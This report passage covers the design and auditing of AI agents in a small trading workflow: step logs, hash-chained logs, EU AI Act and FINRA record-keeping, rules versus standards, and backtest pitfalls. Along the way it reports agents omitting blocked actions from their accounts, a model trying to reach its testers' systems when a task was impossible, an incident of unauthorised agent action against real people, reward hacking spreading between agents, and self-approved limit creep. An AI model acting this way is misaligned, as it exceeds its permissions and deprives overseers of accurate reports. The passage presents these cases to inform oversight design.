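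The agent's own account of its part might be "Proposed 200 shares under row 4, no problems". That would omit the blocked request for 2,000 shares, which the trader should know about. The cap blocked that request, which had an extra zero, but it would not block a mistaken order for 400 shares.

### What an agent can monitor

An agent can usefully watch for missing data, breached limits and departures from the usual path. Ordinary code can detect most of these, for example 29 shares where there should be 30, or a latest price that is two days old. The agent is more useful for finding the cause, such as a company having changed its name and the data supplier now listing its shares under a new symbol.

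To detect a departure, the software needs a definition of the usual path. Schabert and Peters take the most common sequence of tool calls among adherent runs and measure what percentage of those runs follow it. The trader's software could flag every run that departs from that sequence, but this works only if the agent is fairly consistent. When the small model Ministral 3 8B had the whole procedure in its prompt, barely half of its adherent runs followed the most common sequence, so the software would have flagged almost half of them. It could also flag a harmless departure, such as repeating a failed download, and miss a mistake that the agent makes every time.

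An agent should not be the only judge of whether it followed the procedure, because even an honest report can repeat a misreading. This may have happened in some of AISI's tests. A rule checker can confirm from the trace that the agent made the required calls in order, and a second model can judge the steps that involve understanding a text. AISI estimated how much cheating its monitoring model missed by testing it on cases that people had identified by hand.

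Another way to test whether an agent takes shortcuts is to plant one. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) builds shortcuts into computer tasks so that software can detect when an agent uses one, since human inspectors and model judges can both be unreliable. The trader could put a file called "news verdicts" in the folder for a test run. If the agent opens the file instead of reading the headlines, the trace will show the call.

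Some alarms should come from outside the agent's software. AISI once set a task that a configuration error had made impossible. The model wrote and ran code on an outside service to try to reach AISI's own testing systems, which set off a security alert. AISI's *Incident Report* describes a more serious case from July 2026, in which agents took sustained, unauthorised action against real people and organisations. AISI discovered it when its security team noticed unusual data transfers out of its research systems. Because an agent may look for unauthorised workarounds when it cannot complete a task, the trader's procedure should give it a permitted way to stop if the news service is down, such as reporting the fault and proposing no order.

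Agents that can read one another's records may copy what they find there. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents based on six leading models. The agents were told that work passing the visible tests would be accepted. In the first round, when their team's shared record was still empty, 33% cheated. Among agents that saw a teammate's accepted cheat in the record, 94% cheated. When an AI reviewer had rejected the teammate's cheat, 34% still cheated. The habit also carried over to a new problem with an empty record. The cheating rate there was 70% for agents that had earlier seen an accepted cheat and 32% for those that had earlier seen an empty record. A company with many agents should therefore keep its full logs for human investigators and separate monitoring software, and not give them to working agents as examples.

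### Locating a fault

Step records let an investigator find the first step where a correct input led to a wrong output. Suppose the agent proposes 400 shares of Alder Tools instead of 200. The order costs $40,000, so the cap doesn't block it. The record shows that the decision table received a stop distance of 2.5%, for which 400 shares is correct, so the table worked properly. The investigator then checks the previous step. If the stop file returned $95.00 and the agent passed on $97.50, the agent made the error. If the file itself returned $97.50, somebody entered the wrong stop. Without the step records, the trader might have started by rewriting the decision table, even though it was correct.

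Schabert and Peters used such records and an automatic checker to make corrections before their main trials. In four business domains, they found wrong tool names, wrong branching logic, and instructions that conflicted with how a tool worked. A more capable model would not have removed these faults.

### Changes that nobody approved

Repairs can become so quick and easy that nobody reviews them. In the customer-service case described earlier, another agent corrected a procedure in under a minute. If the trader lets an agent adjust the settings and requires approval only for changes of more than 10%, the agent could raise the loss limit by 10% a month, giving a plausible reason each time. After eight changes, the limit would have risen from $1,000 to about $2,144 without any change requiring approval.

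The remedy is to compare each new version with the last one a person approved, rather than the one just before it. The second increase would then need approval because it brings the limit to $1,210, 21% above the approved figure. The software should record the version number in every entry and refuse to run a version that differs too much from the approved one. Financial regulators have their own rules on material changes, which this report covers later.

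A process can also drift while its written rules stay the same. A supplier may update the model, or someone may reword the prompt to reduce referrals. The trader can detect this by tracking results over time. If the agent used to call the news "unclear" for one share in ten and now does so for one in fifty, the trader should find out why. Version records show what changed at about the same time.

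### Tamper-evident logs

A record is worth little in a dispute if its owner can alter it unnoticed. Aristidou predicts that tamper-evident logs will become a normal part of the financial system. The usual method relies on a hash function, a calculation that turns any text into a short code of fixed length. Changing one character of the text produces a completely different code, and nobody knows a practical way to construct a second text with the same code. Each log entry is combined with the code of the entry before it:

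hₙ = H(entryₙ, hₙ₋₁)

Here H is the hash function and hₙ is the code of entry n. If the trader later changes the blocked order from 2,000 shares to 200, the recomputed codes for that entry and every entry after it will no longer match the codes stored in the log.

The chain alone does not stop the trader from recalculating all the codes after the change. To prevent this, the software can send the latest code to an outsider, such as an accountant, every evening. The accountant learns nothing about the trades from the code, but can later check that the log still produces it. The trader can still rewrite anything added since the software last sent a code.

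The method shows that nobody has changed the entries since the outsider received the code, but not that the entries were true. If the agent falsely logs "read the news", the chain preserves the false entry. The method also does not reveal actions that the software never logged. The trader can check for missing orders by comparing the log with the broker's statement, but there may be no outside record of which headlines the agent opened.

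### Record-keeping duties

The EU's AI Act will require automatic logs for AI systems that it classes as high-risk, but an amendment that took effect on 27 July 2026 postponed this requirement. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 12*, it now applies from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products covered by the EU safety laws in Annex I. The original date for the Annex III uses, which include credit assessment, was 2 August 2026, according to the National Law Review. Data Protection Report (2026) gives the same new dates for the duties of providers, which develop the systems, and deployers, which use them.

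Three articles deal with logs:

- Article 12 requires that a high-risk system can record events automatically throughout its life. The logs must help people identify risks and substantial modifications, and monitor the system in use.
- Article 19 requires providers to keep the logs under their control.
- Article 26 requires deployers to keep logs for at least six months, as BAUER GROUP's *Record-Keeping*, a company's compliance guide, summarises it.

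The amendment, published on EUR-Lex, leaves the wording of all three unchanged. But it allows the European Commission to limit some requirements, including those in Articles 12 and 19, for AI in products where other EU safety laws already give equivalent protection.

Article 12 leaves most of the logs' content unspecified. It sets minimum contents only for remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd. Those systems must record when each use began and ended, the database searched, the input that produced a match, and the people who verified the result. A company could comply with the letter of Article 12 with a much less detailed record than the Alder Tools entry.

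These duties do not apply to the trader. Aristidou told Adoni that the Act does not class AI-based algorithmic trading as high-risk, though this could change. The Act's definition of a deployer also excludes people who use AI for personal, non-professional purposes. From December 2027, a bank that uses an agent to assess people's credit will have to keep logs.

In the United States, FINRA's existing rules on supervision and record-keeping apply when a brokerage firm uses AI. FINRA's *GenAI*, its guidance for 2026, suggests that firms store prompts and outputs, track which model version they used and when, and have people check the outputs regularly. For agents, it suggests that firms consider how to track actions and decisions, and warns that long chains of reasoning can make an outcome hard to trace or explain. These are suggestions, and Ruppert states that FINRA's later observations on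 agents create no new legal requirements either. A firm can track its agents differently, but it must still supervise their work and keep the records that the existing rules require.

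## Decisions that resist being written as rules

An outsider can recompute every figure in the Alder Tools record, but not the verdict "not adverse". The trader might try to make the verdict checkable by defining "material adverse news" more fully, for example as news likely to cut the company's profit next year by at least 10%. That definition is enough to classify a profit warning that gives a figure, but somebody still has to judge whether a lawsuit for an unstated sum is likely to cut profit by that much.

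### Open texture

The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart explained the difficulty in *Formalism and Rule-Scepticism*, a chapter of *The Concept of Law* (1961). People agree on how a general word applies to plain cases, but other cases share only some features of the plain ones. A rule against vehicles in a park plainly covers a car, but people could argue either way about roller skates. Hart called this uncertainty open texture. Rules of interpretation can reduce it but not remove it, because they also use general words.

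Hart did not want a complete rule even as an ideal, for two reasons. People cannot foresee every combination of facts, and so they have not settled what they want in the cases they did not foresee. The author of the park rule preferred quiet to cars but never weighed quiet against a child's electric toy car. Similarly, the trader may never have considered whether to buy when the police have just arrested the chief executive for drunk driving. The trader has to decide how much risk is acceptable before the clause has a definite meaning for that case, because the word "adverse" doesn't settle it.

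The trader could decide in advance that every lawsuit counts. Hart objects that such a rule settles future cases "in the dark". Large companies face lawsuits all the time, so the trader would hardly ever buy their shares. A short list limited to profit warnings and bankruptcies, on the other hand, would miss a factory fire.

Lon Fuller, Hart's opponent in a debate over legal rules, doubted that a rule's wording settles even the plain cases. *A Critical Guide to Vehicles in the Park* (Schauer, 2008) recounts his counterexample of a group that wants to mount a working military truck in the park as a war memorial. The truck is a vehicle in ordinary speech, but Fuller thought nobody could tell whether the ban applied without asking what the ban was for. The news clause has the same problem. If a company's annual report repeats a profit warning from three months ago, the words of the clause fit,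 but the trader wanted to avoid buying before a fall in the share price, and that fall has already happened.

### Rules and standards

Lawyers distinguish a rule, such as a speed limit of 55 miles per hour, from a standard, such as a duty to drive at a reasonable speed. In *Rules Versus Standards*, Kaplow (1992) treats this as a difference in timing, with a rule given its content before people act and a standard afterwards. Kaplow argues that rules usually cost more to write, while standards cost more to apply. A refund desk with 1,000 requests a day can therefore justify a long rule, but the trader, who gets about 30 signals a year, may do better to read the news each time.

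Casey and Niblett, in *The Death of Rules and Standards*, expect technology to make this choice unnecessary. Machines would translate a broad goal into a vast catalogue of simple commands, one for each situation. This would make detailed rules much easier to write, but it doesn't answer Hart's point about aims. If the trader has never decided how to treat an arrested chief executive, the machine has to decide, possibly without the trader noticing.

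### Knowledge that experts cannot state

Some decisions have no written rules because the people who make them cannot explain how they do it. *The Silicon Reasonable Person* (Arbel, 2025) describes judgements of reasonableness, such as how fast to drive on a busy street, as intuitive and hard for courts to predict. Similarly, an experienced trader may recognise a worrying resignation without being able to list the signs.

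Past decisions can reveal part of such a rule. Manchanda, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Do Judges Behave Like Algorithms?*, studied more than 22,000 bail decisions by 21 magistrates in Harris County, Texas. For each magistrate, they searched for all the small decision trees (short sequences of questions about age, previous warrants and so on) that predicted the decisions about as well as the best tree. Between 2% and 33% of a magistrate's decisions fitted none of these trees. Excluding those, a small tree matched at least 85% of the decisions of 17 magistrates. Always predicting a refusal would also have done well, though, because the magistrates refused release without cash bail in 82.5% of all cases.

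The decisions that fitted no tree are more informative. Manchanda and colleagues checked a sample of them against the hearing records, and every one involved a recording error, charges in another county, or a detail that the magistrate mentioned but the data lacked. Some of what looks like discretion may therefore be a response to information missing from the data. Before giving up on a rule, the trader could label a few hundred old news stories, look for a pattern, and ask what information the exceptions have in common.

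### Choices that depend on later steps

A step can also be hard to write as a rule because the right choice depends on something that happens later. This is one reason step-by-step delivery lost accuracy in branching procedures. Suppose six of the trader's 30 shares cross on the same evening, and each calls for a $50,000 purchase. The trader has $200,000, enough for four. An agent that goes through the list alphabetically will buy the first four, whether or not they are the best.

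The remedy here is to have the program check all 30 shares before deciding, then rank the signals by a written rule, such as the widest stop distance first. Reordering doesn't help when the decision depends on facts that don't exist yet. An engineer tracing a fault can't write down the third test before seeing the result of the second, and can at most specify in advance which tests are permitted and when to stop.

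### Containing a judgement step

When a judgement has to stay in the process, the trader can narrow the question and set in advance what follows from each answer. The decision table already limits the verdict to "adverse", "not adverse" and "unclear". Further rules can stop some cases from reaching the model and catch unusable replies.

| Situation | Who or what decides | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
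| The news service returns an error | Program | No order; alert the trader |
| No article about the company in the past seven days | Program | Treat as "not adverse" |
| An official filing coded as a bankruptcy | Program | Treat as "adverse" |
| Any other article | Model | "Adverse": no order. "Not adverse": calculate the order. "Unclear": refer to the trader |
| A reply outside the list, or a quotation that is not in the article | Program | Treat as "unclear" |

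The model must also quote the sentence it bases its verdict on. A program can confirm that the sentence appears in the stored article, but not that it supports the verdict. The instructions can include an example answered "unclear" to cover the lawsuit of unstated size. They can also state the purpose of the clause to help the model judge the repeated profit warning.

This resembles common practice. In the n8n templates that Tang and colleagues examined, the most common arrangement was ordinary program logic both before and after the model, found at 27% of the places where a model appeared. But only 684 of the 6,003 templates had error handling that could be traced to a model's output, so most designers seem to have planned little for unusable replies.

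A system without a working "unsure" option tends to decide cases it has no basis for deciding. *The Harness as the Only Mutable Surface* (2026) reports a benchmark of 23,000 credit cases in which some data providers do not respond. In 3,582 cases, the missing evidence ruled out a proper conclusion, and the correct action was to refer the case to a person. A pipeline that ignored the gaps decided 55.1% of those cases anyway. Adding a layer that checked which sources had responded and tried to recover the missing ones cut this to 6.5%.

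How often a model should answer "unclear" depends on the cost of mistakes and referrals. If a wrong answer costs L, a referral costs c, and the person always decides correctly, the model should refer a case when its chance of being wrong exceeds c / L. Suppose wrongly clearing a share costs a trader $1,000, and reading the news costs $5 of the trader's time. The model should refer any share it has more than a 0.5% chance of wrongly clearing. A shop that pays $5 to review a $20 refund should refer only refunds with more than a 25% chance of error.

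A model may be poor at estimating how likely its answer is to be correct, but a practical substitute is to run it twice and refer the case to a person if the answers differ. Jurayj, Holzenberger and Van Durme (2025), in *Language Models and Logic Programs for Trustworthy Tax Reasoning*, tested this on 100 invented tax cases. OpenAI's GPT-5 calculated the tax correctly in 76 cases and wrongly in 24. When they accepted an answer only if two runs agreed, 73 were right, nine were wrong and 18 went unanswered. Agreement doesn't guarantee a correct answer, because in the nine wrong cases both runs had made the same mistake.

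### Testing the step as a classifier

A step that sorts cases into a few categories is a classifier, and the trader can test it like one. The trader collects past news stories and labels each one before seeing the model's answer. The labels should reflect what a reader could have judged that day, not what the share price did next. The stories should also be newer than the model's training data, which might otherwise include the outcome. Here are invented results for 400 stories:

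| Trader's label | Model: "adverse" | Model: "not adverse" | Model: "unclear" | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adverse | 82 | 3 | 15 | 100 |
| Not adverse | 12 | 258 | 30 | 300 |

The model agrees with the trader on 85% of the stories, but this figure doesn't distinguish serious errors from minor ones. The model cleared 3% of the adverse stories, which could lead to bad purchases, and blocked 4% of the harmless ones, which only means missed opportunities. It referred 11% of all stories. A model that always answered "not adverse" would agree with the trader on 75% of the stories while clearing every adverse one.

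Reducing one kind of error can increase another. *Confidently Wrong* (Simpson, Kozak and Doake, 2026) tested Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 on 68 cases under an invented law with nested exceptions. The model rejected seven eligible applicants. A new prompt with an instruction to consider each exemption separately cut that number to four, but the model now accepted 20 applicants who did not qualify. Accuracy fell from 90% to 65%, which shows why prompts need regression tests too.

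The labels need testing too. In the bail study, magistrates treated similar cases alike about 76% of the time, but two magistrates agreed with each other only about 55% of the time. If a second experienced trader disagrees with a label, the best label may be "unclear".

Asking a model the same question repeatedly shows whether its answer is stable. *Silicon Formalism* (Posner and Saran, 2026) cites an experiment by Blair-Stanek and Van Durme in which some older models changed their answer on up to half of the legal questions when asked again, even at the setting that minimises randomness. But a stable answer may still be wrong. Simpson and colleagues took the seven cases that Claude Opus 4.6 had failed and ran each one ten more times, and the model got all 70 runs wrong.

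Rewording a story shows whether the decision depends on style, but only if the facts stay the same. It is easy to change them by accident. Replacing "may lose the contract" with "will lose the contract", for example, makes the loss certain. *Same Facts, Different Remedy* (2026), which tests how models decide reworded versions of the same complaints, used two other models to check the rewrites for changes in amounts, dates, responsibility and certainty. These auditing models were not given the decision each version had received, and they counted as valid only if they flagged at least 80% of 100 deliberately altered texts.

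The trader should also change the definition while keeping the news the same. *Verdict Without the Rule* (2026) tested five models on compliance questions in 20 domains and found that many correct verdicts stayed the same when the researchers deleted the rule, replaced it or reversed its meaning. The models responded much more to these changes where the rule alone determined the outcome. A model could therefore score well on the trader's stories by using a general idea of bad news instead of the trader's definition. The trader would notice this only with an unusual definition, such as one that ignores all lawsuits.

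### The rule of three

Suppose the model makes no errors at all on the test cases. Its true error rate may still be above zero. If the rate is p and the n cases are independent, the chance of seeing no errors is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% gives the highest rate that a clean test leaves plausible at 95% confidence:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3 / n

The 3 appears because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. With 300 independent cases and no errors, the true error rate could still be as high as about 1%. One error among the 300 raises that limit to about 1.6%.

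Each kind of error needs to be counted separately. If only 75 of 300 stories are adverse, a model with a perfect score could still clear up to 4% of adverse news. To lower this limit to 1%, the trader needs 300 adverse stories. If one signal in ten comes with adverse news, the trader's own process will supply three a year, so most of the stories must come from other companies. In the invented results above, the model cleared three of 100 adverse stories, so its true rate could be as high as 7.6%.

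Running a model repeatedly on the same case does not test it on new cases. Posner and Saran tested GPT-5 on a legal question 200 times and found no errors, but these were 25 repetitions of each of eight versions of one dispute. For further runs on those versions, the 95% upper confidence limit on the error rate is about 1.5%. For other disputes of the same type, the limit would be 31% even if the eight versions had been fully independent cases.

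The limit also holds only if future cases resemble the test cases. Suppose the model misjudges 0.5% of familiar stories and 20% of stories about a new kind of event, such as an unprecedented export ban. If the new kind makes up 1% of the news, the overall error rate is about 0.7%. If a trade war raises its share to 20%, the error rate rises to 4.4%, although the model has not changed. A larger test from the quiet period would have made the trader more confident in the 0.7% figure, even though it no longer applied.

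Sometimes the model changes instead. In March 2026, Simpson and colleagues calculated from the 70 failures that Claude Opus 4.6 had at most a 4.2% chance of success per run on those cases. By April, the model available under the same name answered most of them correctly. An unannounced change could also make a model worse. The trader should rerun the labelled set on a schedule and add recent stories to it.

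### Discretion or fixed procedure

In a continuing dispute, one side argues that capable models should be given goals and room for discretion. A fixed procedure repeats its author's mistakes in every run, as happened with the faulty barcode tool. Schabert and Peters point to a similar trade-off among human workers, who become more consistent when they follow strict checklists but less able to catch errors in the checklists themselves. In law, Posner and Saran's *Judge AI* (2026) similarly defends judges who bend a statute to fit the dispute before them, because this avoids absurd outcomes and maintains public confidence.

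There is some evidence that the best models can weigh circumstances. *JusticeAxis* (Tu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) collected real criminal cases from 18 countries. For each case, lawyers wrote up the court's actual judgment and two flawed ones, one that applied the statute regardless of circumstances and one that argued from unsupported grounds. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 came closest to the court's outcome in 120 of 128 test cases and closest to the rigid judgment in seven of the other eight. Gemma 4 31B, a much smaller model from Google, came closest to the court's outcome in only 44 cases and to the unsupported judgment in 58. It may therefore be reasonable to give discretion to one model and not another. The comparison covers only outcomes, so a model could have reached the right outcome for bad reasons.

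But a model that has discretion may not use it. Posner and Saran gave GPT-5 a case that 61 American federal judges had decided in an earlier experiment. A passenger had suffered severe injuries in a car crash, and the judge had to choose between the law of Kansas, which capped part of the damages, and that of Nebraska, which did not. Some versions of the case used a strict rule, the law of the place of the accident, and others used a standard, the law of the state with the "most significant relationship" to the case. Under both the rule and the standard, GPT-5 always gave the answer that the experimenters considered correct, while the judges did so 52% of the time. The judges applied the cap in 31% of cases, although the law called for it in 46%, perhaps because they thought it unjust to the victim. They may have been careless, or they may have used the latitude that a standard is meant to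 give, in which case GPT-5 
applied the standard as if it were a rule.

The opposing side holds that predictability is worth some lost accuracy, because people can test, correct and plan around a process only if they know what it will do. Draft limits on language models in drug manufacturing tend to favor predictability. When a model has discretion, the outcome also depends on which model is used, as the public trading contests suggested. Vanderbilt Law School's *The AI's Philosophy of Contract* describes an experiment that asked five models whether to break a contract when a better offer arrives and the other party can be fully compensated. In the basic version, GPT-5 always advised breaking it, while Claude Opus 4.1 did so 3.9% of the time.

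Several studies compare explicit rules with model judgement on the same cases, and most favour the rules. Simpson and colleagues used 949 cases from nine public legal tasks to test an engine that applies rules drafted by a model, which their company, Aethis, sells. The engine was more accurate than each of three leading models, by up to 41 percentage points on tasks with several conditions. *Reasoners or Translators?* (2026) found that a model combined with a rule solver also coped better than a model alone when tax rules or data changed.

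Jurayj and colleagues estimated the cost of this trade-off in tax cases. Each model translated the tax rules and facts into a program, which a solver ran. If the program failed, the case went to a professional at a cost of $270. Correct answers rose from 56 to 75 for OpenAI's o3. For the stronger GPT-5, they fell from 76 to 53 of 100 cases, but wrong answers also fell, from 24 to 13, and the other 34 cases went to the professional. The estimated cost per case, including penalties and overpaid tax, dropped from $299 to $123. The saving is uncertain because a few large mistakes dominate the $299 estimate, which has a margin of error of $288.

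These comparisons mostly concern questions with one right answer in the text, where it isn't surprising that rules do well. They offer little evidence about cases like the arrested chief executive. The court study is better evidence for those, and it supports discretion only for strong models. It therefore makes sense to choose between rules and discretion for each clause rather than for the whole process.

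The trader can also let the agent use discretion only to object to purchases. The agent may object to any purchase the rule permits, for any reason it can state, but it may never propose one the rule forbids. When it objects, the software holds the order for the trader to review. A mistaken objection takes up two minutes of the trader's time or leads to a missed trade, while a sound one can expose an error in the rule, such as a stop price that nobody adjusted after a stock split. The software should log each objection and the clause it concerns. If the trader keeps agreeing with objections to the same clause, the trader should rewrite the clause and test it again.

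## Validating an AI's suggestion before acting on it

An agent that is allowed to object to purchases will eventually suggest changing the rule itself. Suppose the trader has been setting stops 5% below the purchase price. The agent reports that six shares this year fell to the stop and recovered soon after the trader sold them, and it suggests setting stops at 8% instead. Even if all six cases are real, the new rule may still lose money. Validation means gathering and recording evidence that the new rule works, before any real order depends on it.

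### From suggestion to new version

"Widen the stop" needs a specific number before it can be a rule. For example, the stop on a share bought at $100 could move from $95 to $92. Each share could then lose $8 instead of $5, so the $1,000 loss limit would allow 125 shares instead of 200. The wider stop keeps open some trades that the old one would have closed, but the smaller purchases also earn less when the price rises. If the share rises to $120, the trader makes $2,500 instead of $4,000, and the agent's list of six cases doesn't include this lost profit.

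The trader also has to decide whether the change covers existing holdings. If it did, 200 shares bought at $100 could lose $1,600, so the trader applies it only to new purchases. While writing out the rule, the trader also notices that the original covers when to buy and where to cut a loss, but not when to sell a share that has risen. No backtest can run without that clause. Suppose the trader decides to sell when the 50-day average falls back below the 200-day average.

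A model can draft the new clause, but if it writes free-form code, the code may use future data without anyone noticing. bmpi.dev's *How I Built an AI-Native Quantitative Investment System* describes an investment service whose builder let a model write strategies as ordinary code. Some of the code used future data, which produced excellent backtests and poor live results. The service now mostly limits the model to combining ready-made blocks, such as a moving average or a comparison, and a fixed program runs the result. The trader's backtest could easily make the same mistake. The averages include today's closing price, so a backtest that buys at that close uses a price nobody knew in time. It has to buy at the next morning's price, as the real procedure does.

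Once the table checks and boundary tests pass, the trader can run the backtest. The six trades that prompted the idea cannot test it, because the agent chose a stop wide enough that none of them would have triggered it. *Pseudo-Mathematics and Financial Charlatanism* (Bailey, Borwein and colleagues, 2014) calls results on data used in the design "in-sample" and results on other data "out-of-sample". The trader should therefore reserve some years of data before the agent sees any of them.

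The trader should also choose how to split the data, because agents often do it badly. Bencsik, Velkey and Udvarnoki (2026), in *LLM Agent Performance on Obfuscated Financial Data*, had four Claude models build programs that predict price movements over the next 20 trading days. Each agent also estimated its program's accuracy on data it had held back. Accuracy is a rank correlation, which is 1 if the program ranks the investments perfectly and 0 if its ranking is unrelated to the correct one. Most true scores were around 0.1. Of 162 runs that gave an estimate, 39 overstated the score by more than 0.2.

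Most of these agents had picked their test days at random. The 20-day outcomes of two neighbouring days share 19 days, so an agent that trains on Tuesday and tests on Wednesday has already seen most of the data behind the test outcome. Of the 28 runs that picked days at random, 26 overstated their score by more than 0.2. When the prompt specified test periods separated from the training data by a gap, no run overstated its score by more than 0.049.

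Even a clean test can mislead if it covers only one period. In the same experiment, 96% of the programs scored below zero on the first period of unseen data, yet 98% scored above zero in each of the four years that followed. Judging the programs on the first period alone would have meant discarding nearly all of them.

After the backtest, the trader runs a trial without real money, often called paper trading. The software runs the new rule every evening on live data and records the orders it would have sent. These data did not exist when the trader wrote the rule, so nobody could have fitted the rule to them. Bailey and colleagues praise two researchers who announced a strategy at a conference and promised to publish how it performed over the following six months.

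However, a paper trial is weak evidence of profit. At 30 signals a year, three months yield about eight purchases, and perhaps two or three of those will fall far enough for the two stops to differ. The trial can reveal that the software places the stop wrongly, but it includes too few trades to show that 8% is better than 5%. Paper trading also cannot reproduce all the difficulties of executing orders in a real market, according to *Exploring the Limits of Large Language Models as Quant Traders* by Nof1, a startup that runs trading contests between models.

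A named person then approves or rejects the change. This makes that person responsible for deciding whether the evidence is good enough and the risk acceptable, though it adds no new data. CFA Institute's *When AI Trades, Who Is Responsible?* (2026), a blog post for investment professionals, recommends that someone challenge each change to an agent's limits and that the firm record the reasons for it. It warns that firms widen limits to reduce interruptions and never tighten them again. It cites the investment firm Two Sigma as an example of weak oversight. The firm settled charges for $90 million in 2025 after a researcher altered live trading models for nearly four years without adequate supervision.

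If the trader approves the wider stop, it goes into version 8 of the rules, and the software keeps version 7 so the trader can restore it. The trader should also write down beforehand what would justify going back, for example three months in which the new version's losses exceed those in the worst quarter of the backtest.

### When the model remembers the test period

The model's training text may cover the period that the trader has reserved for testing. If the trader backtests the whole procedure on 2020, the agent has to judge whether headlines from that year are adverse, but its training text may describe what each share did next. This doesn't affect the arithmetic in the rule, but it may affect the suggestion itself, because a model trained on accounts of how far shares fell in 2020 before they recovered may be more likely to suggest an 8% stop.

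Gao, Jiang and Yan (2025), in *Detecting Lookahead Bias in LLM Forecasts*, measure this memory with a simple question. They give a model only a company's name, its stock symbol and a date, and ask whether the share rose or fell that day. The model may answer "up", "down" or "unknown", and its recall score is

recall = P(up) + P(down)

where P is the probability the model assigns to each answer. In July 2020 the camera company Kodak announced a $765 million government loan to make drug ingredients, and the next day its shares traded about 318% higher. Asked about that day without any headline, Meta's Llama 3.3 70B gave "up" a probability of about 99.99%. A backtest that showed the model the loan announcement and counted "positive" as a successful forecast might have measured nothing but memory.

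The average recall score across many companies was well above zero for years before the model's training cutoff, the date its training data end, and then fell almost to zero. Before the cutoff, the model's reading of headlines predicted the next day's returns better for companies and dates with higher recall scores. An increase of one standard deviation in the score strengthened the prediction by about a third. This advantage disappeared after the cutoff.

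Newer models have also memorized a good deal of market history. Wang (2026), in *LLM Trading Agents Earn Beta, Not Alpha*, asked OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna how individual shares had moved over 20-day periods in 2022, without giving it any data. Its answers had a rank correlation of 0.69 with the actual movements. It named the right direction 75% of the time, compared with 53% for always choosing the more common direction. For periods after its training cutoff, the correlation was 0.25, which is consistent with chance.

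*Profit Mirage* (Li, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) tested five published trading agents on GPT-4o, whose training data end in October 2023. It compared their performance in a half-year of 2021 and a half-year of 2024, when the market rose by similar amounts (13.8% and 13.4%). The agents' returns were 50% to 72% lower in the 2024 period, and their Sharpe ratios, which measure return per unit of risk, were 51% to 62% lower.

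This drop does not prove that memory was the cause. Xu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating LLM Trading Agents*, point out that market conditions also differ in a later period, and that two half-years with the same overall gain can still favor different strategies. Li and colleagues found stronger evidence in another test, where they altered the agents' inputs, for instance by removing important events or replacing prices with random ones, and 69% to 82% of the predictions stayed the same.

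The test software can also give a trading rule information from the future. Wang tested a rule that buys a stock for a day after the company reports better results than expected, and bets on a fall after worse ones. When the software matched headlines to prices by calendar date, the rule appeared to earn 0.32% per trade. But 178 of the headlines had appeared after the market closed, so the rule was trading at prices set before the news came out. When the software withheld each headline until its actual publication time and delayed each trade until the next market opening, the rule lost 0.067% per trade.

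Several remedies work only in part. Telling a model to ignore everything after a certain date suppresses only some later facts, according to research reviewed in *Can LLMs Take the Pulse of the Economy?* (2026). Hiding company names and dates removes only some clues. *DatedGPT* (2026) takes a more thorough approach, training separate models on text up to a fixed date. It also reports that knowledge of the future raised one model's Sharpe ratio from 3.20 to 3.65, a gain of 14%. This is much smaller than the losses Li and colleagues found, so the effect probably varies a lot with the model and the task.

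Testing only on data from after the cutoff ensures that the outcomes weren't in the model's training data, provided the cutoff is right. Xu and colleagues note that the developer states the cutoff and that this is not an independent check. The bigger drawback is the short history. Wang lists a cutoff of June 2026 for Anthropic's Claude Haiku 5.5, which leaves about five months of later data by early December. At 30 signals a year, the trader's rule would have produced about 12, all in the same market conditions. With each new model that has a later cutoff, test data has to accumulate again.

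The trader can reduce the problem by testing the two parts of the procedure separately. An ordinary program can test the crossings and stops on decades of prices, and the trader can check the verdicts against their labelled set of recent news stories.

### The best of a hundred worthless rules

Even a program with no memory can produce a misleading backtest if somebody runs it often enough. The trader's rule has three obvious settings: the lengths of the short and long averages, and the stop. Five choices for each average and four for the stop make 100 variants, which an agent could test in minutes. It would then suggest the one that performed best.

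Bailey and colleagues calculated how good the best variant will look if none of them has any merit. They use the Sharpe ratio, which divides the average return above that of a safe investment by the standard deviation of the returns, and they express it per year. A worthless rule has a true ratio of zero, but over a single year luck spreads the measured ratio around zero in a bell curve with a standard deviation of about 1. Among N independent worthless rules, the expected best ratio is approximately

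E[max] ≈ (1 − γ) · Z⁻¹(1 − 1/N) + γ · Z⁻¹(1 − 1/(N·e))

Here γ is about 0.577, e is about 2.718, and Z⁻¹(x) is the point on a standard bell curve below which a share x of the results lie. For N = 100 the two points are Z⁻¹(0.99) = 2.33 and Z⁻¹(0.9963) = 2.68, so

E[max] ≈ 0.423 × 2.33 + 0.577 × 2.68 ≈ 2.53

The rule's expected ratio on new data is zero, but an investor who saw a ratio of 2.5 without knowing about the other 99 variants would think the rule was excellent. Even with only ten variants, the expected best ratio is 1.57.

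More data reduces the expected best ratio, but slowly. With y years, it shrinks by a factor of √y, so the best of 100 worthless rules still has an expected ratio of about 1.13 over five years and 0.80 over ten. Bailey and colleagues calculate that with five years of data, a researcher who tries more than 45 independent variants can expect to find a worthless one with a ratio of 1.

The formula overstates the problem for the trader because it assumes the variants are independent. A rule with a 5% stop and one with a 6% stop make mostly the same trades, so 100 such variants may offer no more chances of a lucky result than 10 or 20 independent ones. But the trader usually doesn't know how many variants the agent tested. The agent may report only the best one, so the trader should count the backtests in the trace, including abandoned ones.

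Reserved data protect against this only if they haven't been used to choose among rules. A single worthless rule has about a 2% chance of showing a Sharpe ratio above 2 on one reserved year. If the agent sends 20 worthless suggestions and the trader tests them all on that year, the best will show a ratio of about 1.9, and the year can no longer serve as an independent test. *The Deflated Sharpe Ratio* (Bailey and López de Prado, 2014) gives a correction for the number of trials and for returns that do not follow a bell curve.

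Even researchers often neglect these precautions. Xu and colleagues reviewed 18 studies of trading with language models and found none that corrected its results for the number of variants tried. Of the 16 studies where the model's memory could matter, 11 gave no information about it and none dealt with it fully. One system, FinMem, used the risk setting that gave the highest return in the test period itself. FinMem also had the largest fall in returns, 72%, when Li and colleagues tested it on a later period, which may be partly due to how that setting was chosen.

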